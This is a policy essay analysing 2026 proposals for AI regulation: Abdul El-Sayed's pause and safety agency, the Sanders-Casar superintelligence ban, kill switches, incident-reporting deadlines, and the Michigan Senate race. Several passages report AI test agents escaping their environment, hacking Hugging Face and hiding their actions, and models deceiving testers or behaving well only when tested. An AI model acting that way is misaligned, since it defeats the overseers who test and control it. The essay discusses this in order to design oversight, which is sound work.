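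The usual protections are published standards, written reasons for each decision, and a right to appeal to a court. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came without published standards. Fixed terms for an agency's leaders also help, though less than they once did. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although the law allows a president to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. El-Sayed can't assume that a statute will keep an agency independent.

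Governments should still regulate AI, despite the risk that they will abuse their powers. A president can already use export controls, defense contracts and emergency powers against AI companies, so the alternative to rules that a court can check is often improvised orders that it can't. The risk of abuse is the best reason to give an agency narrow powers. An agency that may block a model only for specified dangers has less to threaten a company with than one that may consider anything in the public interest.

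### What the argument supports

The argument justifies some power to inspect frontier models and stop those that are too risky. It supports inspection during development as well as before release, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. It also supports requiring companies to report failures that did little damage, since officials would otherwise learn the risks only after a disaster.

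The argument gives some support to measures that need no inspectors. Congress could require AI companies to carry insurance, as Texas did with oil producers, so that insurers would have a reason to check their safety. But no insurer could cover $5 trillion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the harm could easily have been much worse. A company would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money. This would help with the gap in the example, but courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which is as hard for a jury as for an agency.

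Public ownership alone would not protect the public. Suppose a public fund owned half of the $500 billion company. It would get $5 billion of the earnings from the release and face an expected loss of $2.5 billion on its shares. Fund managers whose job was to make money would vote for the release, just as private investors would. They would vote against it only if they also had to count the harm to everyone else, as the directors in Sanders's bill would. That duty and the power to block a release would together protect the public, and a regulator can have both without owning shares.

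Publicly owned operators don't have a better safety record, either. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. Power plants and waterworks are very different from AI labs, but the finding gives reason to doubt that public ownership in itself makes operators careful.

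El-Sayed's other complaint, that companies are building AI for the few, counts in favor of public ownership, since half the shares would bring the public half the profits. But a tax could also share the gains, so he would still have to show that public ownership is the better way to do it.

The argument doesn't justify a pause either. If the model in the example had a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster, the expected harm would be $5 billion, less than the $10 billion it would earn, and a sensible overseer would allow it. A pause would stop this model along with the more dangerous one. That would make sense if nobody could yet tell the two apart, if the danger arose during training, before there was a finished model to inspect, or if competition kept any one company from slowing down. El-Sayed may be right about all three, but someone could accept his sentence on CBS and still reject them.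 Cox, who wanted a bigger federal role and no moratorium, was close to that position.

### Sacks and Trump

David Sacks gave the opposing view in a CBS interview on 14 September. He had stepped down as the White House's AI "czar" by June, but CBS still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. Sacks argued that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, and suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic", he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

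He has a point that developers should be responsible for making their models safe, since only they can change how a model behaves. Regulated industries also hold the manufacturer responsible. Boeing, for example, is responsible for building safe planes, and the FAA checks whether it has. Making developers responsible is therefore compatible with oversight, unless it means that nobody else may check.

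Sacks's position is hardest to defend where a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. One could reasonably rely on ordinary lawsuits and the market to discipline AI companies over most products, such as a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. But they would not make a company worth $500 billion care about the other $4.5 trillion in damage from a $5 trillion disaster. If Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, that is a reason to be wary of its advice on regulation, but also not to let it be the sole judge of its own safety.

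The charge of panic is partly fair, since one researcher's resignation had caused more alarm than any new finding, and hurried legislators can write bad laws. But even someone who thought the talk of extinction absurd would have to explain the Hugging Face breach.

Trump went further than Sacks. Gehrke reported on 16 September that Trump had called concerns about AI a "HOAX" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Even a brilliant president would need to find out what was happening inside the companies and have the legal authority to stop it. In June, Trump's own Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the concerns were a hoax. His safeguard would also last only as long as his presidency, whereas a statute would bind his successors, whatever their intelligence.

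## September and October 2026: the proposed pause, bans and safety agency

On 9 September, El-Sayed backed a pause. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had announced a bill that would impose one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, six days earlier, but had not yet released its text. El-Sayed based his October plan, "AI Under Control", on that bill and went further in several places.

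### From announcement to bill

The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence presented it on Wednesday 23 September, still without a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It is now S. 5493. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and the government technology site MeriTalk both date its introduction to 3 September, but a press release that day from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) confirms that the sponsors had not released the full text.

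The sponsors appear to have narrowed the definition of superintelligence after publishing their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), on 3 September. The summary included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models on sale in 2026 arguably met that standard. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the later text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody can test directly.

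### What the bill would ban

The bill therefore also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". It defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, and modify the system's own functions. Using such a system only inside the company counts as deploying it.

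Reason argues that this would outlaw AI already in use, and the sponsors' September press release supports that argument by describing today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. But the leading general-purpose models write the best code, and a model that writes excellent code can help with AI research whether or not anyone uses it for that. The ban on possession is also a problem for open models, because someone who had downloaded one with a listed trait could be breaking the law by keeping it.

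People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. The criminal penalties cover both deliberate and reckless violations. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Developers know that a larger model may acquire unplanned abilities, so a prosecutor could call almost any frontier training run reckless. Congress could avoid this by punishing people who hide a dangerous ability or keep using it, and giving those who report it time to remove it. The sponsors' summary suggests a similar approach, because the new regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

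That regulator would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on an international ban.

The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Staffing is a poor test of safety. The Senate took three years to confirm a director for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. A similar fight over an AI secretary could prolong the pause long after the rules were ready. A president who disliked the pause could end it by filling the department quickly and issuing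 weak rules.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach".

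### What El-Sayed added

Abdul for U.S. Senate published "AI Under Control" on 13 October. In it, El-Sayed kept his June proposals for public ownership and public boards, and cited the Hugging Face breach and later incidents on government systems as reasons for further measures. He also wrote that recent warnings put the odds of human extinction within a decade "as high as 10%", which understates Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

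| | Sanders and Casar's bill | El-Sayed's October plan |
|---|---|---|
| End of the pause | The department is staffed and has set rules | Rules and enforcement exist, and independent scientists certify safety |
| New AI data centers | Not in the sponsors' summary | Wait until the pause ends |
| AI that does AI research | Bans systems with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate it | Also bans recursive self-improvement as a process |
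| Shutdown | Bans systems that subvert shutdown commands | Also requires a working kill switch and regular drills |
| Scientific board | Advises the department | Outsiders choose it, and it helps govern the agency |
| Reports of escapes | Not in the sponsors' summary | Within 24 hours |

El-Sayed's proposed freeze on data centers reversed his January opposition to a moratorium. Sanders had introduced a separate bill in March, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), to stop new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. El-Sayed's version would also stop data centers meant only to run existing models, such as a facility that reads scans for a hospital network, unless Congress exempted them.

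### How a pause would work

El-Sayed would pause the training and release of "the most powerful AI systems" but gives no threshold. If Congress used the bill's figure of 10²⁵ operations, the pause would apply to far more than the few leading companies. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can do that much training in a month.

Existing models could presumably stay on the market, because he would freeze only training and release. But developers keep training a model after they release it, to fix errors and block new kinds of misuse. California's law counts the computing used in that later work toward a model's total, so under the same method every repair to a model above the threshold would count as frontier training. Safety researchers also train models, for example to plant a hidden flaw and see whether their tests can find it. A law that stopped this work would waste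 much of the time a pause is supposed to provide. Congress could allow repairs and safety experiments up to a small fraction of the computing used in the original training, and have an inspector check their purpose.

Enforcement inside the United States looks manageable. Frontier training takes huge numbers of chips in a few large data centers, whose operators know who is renting the chips. The agency could require operators to report large training runs and could check the reports against electricity use.

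### When the pause would end

El-Sayed writes in his introduction that development must stop until guardrails ensure that "all risks to human safety are eliminated", a much stricter condition than the ones in his detailed proposals. No technology meets that standard, so a pause that depended on it would never end.

The FDA approves a drug when the evidence shows that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in the 1960s. Although the drug is still just as dangerous to a fetus, the FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. An AI agency could similarly allow vetted laboratories to use a model that is good at biology while keeping it from the public.

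Nuclear power plants are a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, which El-Sayed also uses, because the government makes the weapons itself and doesn't license them for sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" from plants, which allows some risk. Under one of its guidelines, a reactor should have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious core damage each year. With about 94 reactors in the country, that limit would allow roughly one such accident a century.

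Engineers can estimate a number like that because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model would try to escape, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Certification by independent scientists is therefore more realistic than eliminating all risk, but El-Sayed would still have to define certification. Requiring a panel of nine to agree unanimously would let one member keep the pause going indefinitely, while requiring only five votes would make the result depend on who chose the panel.

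The panel would also need something specific to certify, but El-Sayed's scientists would apparently have to vouch for frontier AI as a whole, including models that nobody has built. The FDA, by contrast, approves drugs one at a time. It would be better to end the general pause once the agency could do its job, then require each developer to show that its next model was safe enough to train and, later, to release. Nuclear regulators have traditionally issued one permit to build a plant and another to run it, and the Sanders bill has a similar sequence.

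### Arguments about a pause

The bill's sponsors point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. A legal pause would hold all three to those promises at once, so none would lose customers by keeping its word. Its effect on the world's safety would depend mainly on what happens outside those companies.

If American companies stop and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and its influence over how AI develops. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", though he added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, the country could pause briefly and stay ahead. American models also help Chinese developers advance. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and a pause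 would leave fewer new answers to copy. But these arguments support a pause of months, and El-Sayed sets no time limit.

Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control, and recalls that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan didn't give up American missiles first, so the example supports a joint pause better than a unilateral one. The history of nuclear testing is a closer comparison. A moratorium that began in 1958 ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In 1992 Congress stopped American tests, a year after Moscow stopped its own. China kept testing until July 1996, then stopped and signed the test ban treaty that September. A country that pauses first can persuade a rival to follow, but it may have to wait years.

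Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies took part, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international deal, but replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't answer the objection about China. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law.

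**Open models.** A pause can't recall models that people have already downloaded, and an American law can't stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing new ones. People could keep adapting those models for cyberattacks while the American companies that might have built better defenses were paused. But adapting an old model takes far less computing power than training a much more capable one, and usually achieves less. A pause would therefore do little about the dangers of existing models, but could delay the more capable systems that worry Coxon and Hubinger. Defenders would still need access to good models during the pause, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

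Seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but a training run has no such signature. Satellite images can reveal a large data center and help estimate its power use, but they can't easily show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Very large runs would be the hardest to hide. Verifying a treaty would probably require a register of advanced chips and inspectors on site.

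Any fixed threshold also weakens over time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁴, two years later, and a rule that still used the old figure would no longer cover it. Regulators would have to lower the threshold regularly during a long pause, which would bring more and smaller companies under the rule.

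**Lost benefits.** A pause would delay the benefits of the next models, including medical research that might save lives. Suppose a year's delay led to 8.2 million deaths that could have been prevented, about one in eight of all deaths in the world that year. That figure is probably far too high, but it is only 0.1% of humanity. A year's pause would, on average, save more lives than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.8%.

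By this calculation, a pause looks like an easy choice, but only if it lowers the risk. If it let a less careful developer take the lead, it could raise the risk by just as much, and the same calculation would then favor not pausing. The dispute is therefore more about China and how researchers would use the time than about the value of medical progress.

Companies could come out of a pause with a sudden jump in capability. Sevilla and Roldán found in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the computation used to train leading models had been multiplying by four to five each year. If companies kept buying chips at the same pace through a two-year pause, their next models could use 16 to 25 times as much computation as their last. Researchers would then have no models of intermediate size to learn from. El-Sayed's freeze on new data centers would reduce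 the jump, and this is the best argument for it. Congress could also limit how much larger each new model may be than the one before.

Others fear that a temporary pause would become permanent, because an official who ends it takes the blame for any disaster that follows. There is some evidence against this. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after writing a procedure for reviewing such experiments. But that pause lasted more than three years, and it covered a small field with few investors waiting for it to end. An AI pause should expire on a set date, perhaps after a year, unless Congress votes to extend it, so that Congress has to defend a longer pause in public.

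### The ban on recursive self-improvement

El-Sayed would permanently ban recursive self-improvement, which he defines as AI taking control of frontier research and creating a "self-reinforcing doom loop". His June plan had asked only for safety reviews and limits. Casar also wants such a ban, and said in November that a "skinny bill" covering only this might attract Republicans. According to Reason, the Sanders bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

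The concern is that progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise. If the first generation of models took six months to develop and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, ten generations would take about 27 months instead of 60. An agency that needed a year to write a rule would fall several generations behind.

AI already does part of this research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

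In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. If one company can give such different impressions within two months, a regulator can't rely on companies to report when recursive self-improvement has begun.

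These figures don't measure how much faster research is going. Even if AI did 46% of all research work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the work would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. At 90%, the limit would be ten times. If AI does a share f of the work, the limit is 1/(1 − f), which rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Waiting for a dramatic speed-up before acting could therefore leave little time. The actual speed-up would be below the limit, because experiments also take computing power and time to run.

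Congress could draw the line in several places:

| What the law bans | What it would catch in autumn 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models able to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it | The leading models, by the Sanders bill's sponsors' own description | Outlaws tools that have many other uses |
| AI in control of frontier research | Probably nothing, since people still direct the work | May take effect too late |
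| AI doing more than a set share of research tasks | Depends on the share and how officials count tasks | Companies can divide tasks to stay under the limit |
| Starting a large training run or changing its design without human approval | Any company that lets agents do this alone | Managers may approve work they haven't understood |

El-Sayed's wording fits the second row, so his ban might change nothing at first. A rule requiring human approval looks the most practical. It would let engineers use AI to find bugs while keeping people responsible for the decisions that produce a more capable model. Inspectors could check the company's logs to see who approved each run, what they had read and how long they took. The agency could also limit how much computing power AI agents may use for experiments before a person reviews the results.

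This rule wouldn't stop the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, because the process could keep speeding up even if people approved every step. To slow it, the government would have to limit the size or frequency of training runs, which is closer to a permanent version of the pause.

### The kill switch

Under El-Sayed's plan, developers of the most powerful systems would need a working way to slow them down, suspend them or turn them off. Companies that run data centers or rent out computing power would have to cut off access when lawfully ordered to. The plan also calls for regular drills. He points out that part of this is already in a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, which would require a kill switch for some AI systems.

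The idea has other supporters. Governor Gavin Newsom of California promoted a switch to halt dangerous releases in November, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Trump hinted at such technology when he said that we "always have something to stop them", according to Scribner's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

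A switch helps only if someone knows there is a reason to press it. In July OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any time, but it hadn't noticed that they were attacking Hugging Face. A drill should therefore test detection too, for instance by having a harmless agent leave its test environment unannounced and timing how long staff take to find and stop it. A switch also can't stop a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen and is running on other computers.

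Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. El-Sayed's phrase "lawful order" doesn't settle whether an agency could act alone or would need a judge's approval. Hospitals, banks and power companies may be using the same model as an agent that has gone wrong, so shutting the model down everywhere could do more damage than the agent.

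Stock exchanges handle a similar problem by publishing in advance what will trigger a halt. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. An AI rule could also begin with a narrow measure, such as cutting off one group of agents from the internet, and allow a complete shutdown only if the attack continued. The agency could act immediately, but should have to justify the order to a court within a few days. Otherwise a president could use the switch to punish a company.

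### A watchdog with teeth

The AI safety agency would be able to inspect labs, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown. The inspectors in the earlier Marram example needed these powers, which would also cover models still in development. El-Sayed wants the agency to be both cabinet-level and independent, which is difficult to arrange because presidents can dismiss cabinet members. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president.

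The federal center that tests AI models already has a problem with independence. Its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three newer bills would nevertheless put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, where the center is now.

El-Sayed proposes a scientific board chosen by people outside the agency. If the board only gave advice, an agency head could ignore it. If it could make binding decisions, such as ending the pause, the Constitution would require the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint its members. The National Academies of Sciences could then give the president a list of candidates, but could not appoint members. The law could also require the agency to publish the board's advice and explain any decision to reject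 it.

Industry fees would pay for the agency, sparing it some of the yearly fights over funding in Congress. Nuclear plants already pay nearly all of their regulator's costs. But the country has dozens of reactors and only a few frontier AI companies. If three companies paid most of the fees, the agency would lose much of its income when one of them closed or stopped frontier work. Congress could prevent this by setting the total in law and dividing it among the remaining companies.

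If testing found a danger, the agency would have to act automatically and publish any exemption. Bank regulators have had a similar rule since 1991, which requires them to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls. Those steps never began at Silicon Valley Bank, because its official capital ratios left out most of the losses on its bonds and looked healthy almost until it failed. An AI trigger would fail in the same way if a model behaved well only during tests, so the agency would also need discretion to act on other evidence, such as a model's escape or an employee's warning.

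El-Sayed would also stop the agency's officials from ever profiting from the companies they regulate. A permanent ban on industry jobs would make engineers harder to hire, as it would his public directors. A ban on owning shares while in office, followed by a few years' wait before taking an industry job, would remove much of the temptation with less harm to hiring.

### Reporting within 24 hours

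Developers would have to alert the government within 24 hours whenever an AI system escaped its test environment, gained unauthorized access, or deceived its testers. State laws allow more time and cover fewer incidents.

| Rule | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed's plan | 24 hours | Escapes, unauthorized access, deception of testers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents |
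| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents |

The New York deadline applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers will also have to publish safety frameworks. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

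Under California's definition of a critical safety incident, which Counsel Stack reproduces, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke deception. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, but OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing and the test was of hacking rather than deception. The company's lawyers could easily have argued otherwise, whereas El-Sayed's rule would clearly have covered the escape.

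His shorter deadline might have made no difference in that case. OpenAI connected its test to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. That would meet a 24-hour deadline that started when the company discovered the cause, but one that started when the agents escaped would have passed before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. El-Sayed doesn't specify which he means. Starting the deadline at discovery would reward companies that didn't look very hard, so the law should start it when a company knew or should have known about the escape.

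The rule on deception needs an exception like California's. Testers deliberately tempt models to lie, and a careful company might catch them lying hundreds of times a day. If each case needed its own report, officials would struggle to find the serious ones, and companies would have a reason to test less. A monthly summary of deception during tests would be enough, with the 24-hour deadline kept for escapes and unauthorized access. Nuclear plants similarly must notify federal regulators within an hour of declaring an emergency but have up to eight hours to report some less urgent events.

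El-Sayed's plan would also protect whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* (2026). California's SB 53 already protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Someone who worked on pretraining, as Coxon did, might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a crime or other violation. A federal law could cover everyone at a frontier company, including contractors, and let them speak to the agency even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement.

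Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, adding a check that does not depend on company reports or whistleblowers. It is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can compare a company's internal records with the incidents it has reported and find any it left out. But a yearly audit could come many months after an escape, and an auditor cannot order a shutdown.

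## October to December 2026: the general election and the prospects in Congress

El-Sayed published his October plan three weeks before the election, but he and the Republican Mike Rogers argued much more about prices, tariffs and health care than about frontier AI. When AI came up, the subject was often data centers.

### Rogers's moratorium

At a debate in Grand Rapids on 8 October, Rogers supported a one-year statewide moratorium on new data centers so that communities could study their effects on water, power and property taxes. He also wanted all the property tax from a data center to go to residents of the town that hosts it, according to Fox 17's *Abdul El-Sayed and Mike Rogers spar in Michigan Senate debate*. Schools and counties, which normally receive part of that money, would have lost their share.

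El-Sayed defended his January terms, which would have let construction continue. Rogers, the Republican, therefore had the stricter position on data centers for five days. El-Sayed's October plan then called for a nationwide freeze on new data centers until the pause on frontier AI ends. Rogers's moratorium would have needed a state law, which a US senator can't pass. It dealt only with data centers' effects on their neighbors and would not have stopped a company from training a dangerous model in another state, such as Texas.

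El-Sayed told the debate audience that he wanted AI to be under democratic and public control instead of being left to private investors. He also warned that AI could eliminate nearly 50% of white-collar jobs, a broader claim than Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast that it could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs.

The candidates also disagreed about Flock cameras, which read license plates and let police search for a car. El-Sayed wanted federal limits on surveillance technology. Rogers, a former FBI agent, supported surveillance tools for counterterrorism. He would leave decisions about cameras that record people who have committed no crime to state and local governments.

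### Investments and donors

In August El-Sayed's campaign accused Rogers of running for the Senate "to cash in" on data centers. It relied on reporting by the investigative news site The Lever, which, according to the Michigan Democratic Party, found that Rogers held between $1.7 million and $2.6 million in companies that could gain from tech-friendly policies. His holdings included $100,001 to $250,000 in a Blackstone real estate trust. Blackstone was helping to develop the $16 billion data center at Saline.

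Data centers made up 29% of the trust's portfolio, so roughly $29,000 to $72,500 of Rogers's investment was in them. Abdul for Senate's *ICYMI* (2026) adds that people with AI and data center investments had given Rogers's campaign nearly $150,000, including $34,500 from seven Blackstone executives. The total was less than 1% of the $23 million he had raised by late October. Rogers's investments gave him a conflict of interest that voters could reasonably care about, but by October he was proposing a moratorium that would, if anything, have hurt those investments.

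Curtis (2026) responded on the conservative site Townhall, in *El-Sayed Hits Rogers for Profiting From AI*, by pointing out that El-Sayed's own mutual fund benefited from the AI boom. *El-Sayed, Rogers face voter opposition to data centers in crucial Senate race* (Allnutt, 2026) reported that his holdings were limited to mutual funds. Most people who save for retirement in the stock market own some shares in AI companies this way, without choosing the companies. El-Sayed's policies would also cost him money, because the Sanders bill would halve the value of his fund's stakes in the companies the bill covers.

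### Money from the AI industry

In June, The New Republic asked El-Sayed whether he worried that the AI industry's political groups would spend against him, as they had against Alex Bores in New York. "I'm just not afraid of them," he said, and added, "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?" A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.

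He had some reason for confidence. Fortune (2026) concluded that by late June AI companies had spent millions across 35 elections and were "getting very little in return". But Bores had just lost, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told the magazine it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

By late October, outside groups had reported spending $127.4 million against El-Sayed and $31.3 million for him, according to Semblen's *Michigan Senate 2026 ads*. These totals probably include the Democratic primary. SLF PAC, which supports Republican Senate candidates, spent $41.4 million of the money used against him. One of its ads said he wanted to "defund the police" and release criminals early. The totals can't show how much came from people who made their money in AI, because those donors can give to a party's super PAC, which can then run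 ads about other issues, such as crime.

El-Sayed was not short of money himself. His campaign had raised $53.8 million by mid-October, more than twice as much as Rogers's.

### The result and the role of AI

Nissen (2026) reported in *Abdul El-Sayed triumphs in bitter US Senate contest over Mike Rogers* that El-Sayed won on 3 November and will be the first Muslim to serve in the Senate.

In an August poll that Allnutt cites, 62% of likely Michigan voters opposed data center development in the state. This is the clearest sign that AI mattered to voters there. Michigan splits about evenly between the parties, so that majority must have included many Republicans, which helps explain Rogers's moratorium. But the poll is weak evidence that AI decided anyone's vote. Someone can oppose data centers because of electricity bills and have no opinion on superintelligence. And by the middle of October,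 voters who cared most about stopping construction could have chosen either candidate.

The end of the campaign was mostly about issues other than AI. Two weeks before the vote, the candidates were making their closing arguments on the economy and differed over tariffs and health care (Shaykhet, 2026, *Michigan Senate candidates Mike Rogers and Abdul El-Sayed clash on economy*). The headline topics of their last debate, on 21 October, were jobs, the auto industry and education (CBS News, *El-Sayed, Rogers touch on Michigan jobs, auto industry and education*).

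Democrats also did well across the country. They won Senate races in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas for the first time in decades. A swing that large would have helped almost any Democrat in Michigan, whatever their views on AI. El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can propose public ownership and a pause and still win a closely divided state, but not that Michigan voted for either proposal.

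A better test would compare El-Sayed's results with those of the Democratic candidate for governor, who was on the same ballot. If El-Sayed did unusually well in townships that were fighting data centers, the issue may have helped him. This would still reveal little about support for public directors or a pause.

### Statements as senator-elect

On 3 December El-Sayed repeated his call for a pause and a cabinet-level safety agency in response to a joint statement on encryption by eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies supported the government's advice to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. AI's recent success with unsolved mathematical problems had made the move more urgent, because a model might find a weakness in the older methods that keep bank logins and private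 messages secret. The federal cybersecurity agency said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

El-Sayed was "glad" about the warning but asked whether companies "poised to make trillions" from AI should control its future. *Abdul El-Sayed puts billionaires on notice over AI crypto fears, MLB lockout* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that protecting Americans is the job of elected officials, "not Silicon Valley billionaires". He also called for "rethinking the incentives driving this tech entirely", which could refer to public ownership, though he didn't use the term.

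A pause could keep stronger models out of the search for weaknesses in the old encryption while banks and agencies replace their software, so the two measures would work well together. The pause would not make the old encryption safe, because people could keep searching with the models they already have.

His wording differed from the October plan in two ways that would matter in a bill. He asked for a pause on frontier "research", while the plan would stop training and release. Research could include the safety work a pause is supposed to make time for. He also described an agency that would "monitor" threats, a much weaker power than blocking a release. He was probably being brief because this was a social media post.

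### What Democrats plan to do

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. They are preparing a "flood" of bills on AI and data centers, according to lawmakers and congressional aides cited in *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). Early plans include protecting households from rising energy prices and defining when AI companies are liable for harm their products cause. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes a record one-day loss in the Nasdaq stock index to a sell-off of AI chip stocks over the coming rules.

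Every bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will expire, including Sanders's bills on public ownership, data centers and superintelligence. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and El-Sayed could then be a sponsor from the start.

Democrats disagree about how far to go in regulating AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda "on day one". Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to lead the House Science Committee, promises "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the superintelligence bill.

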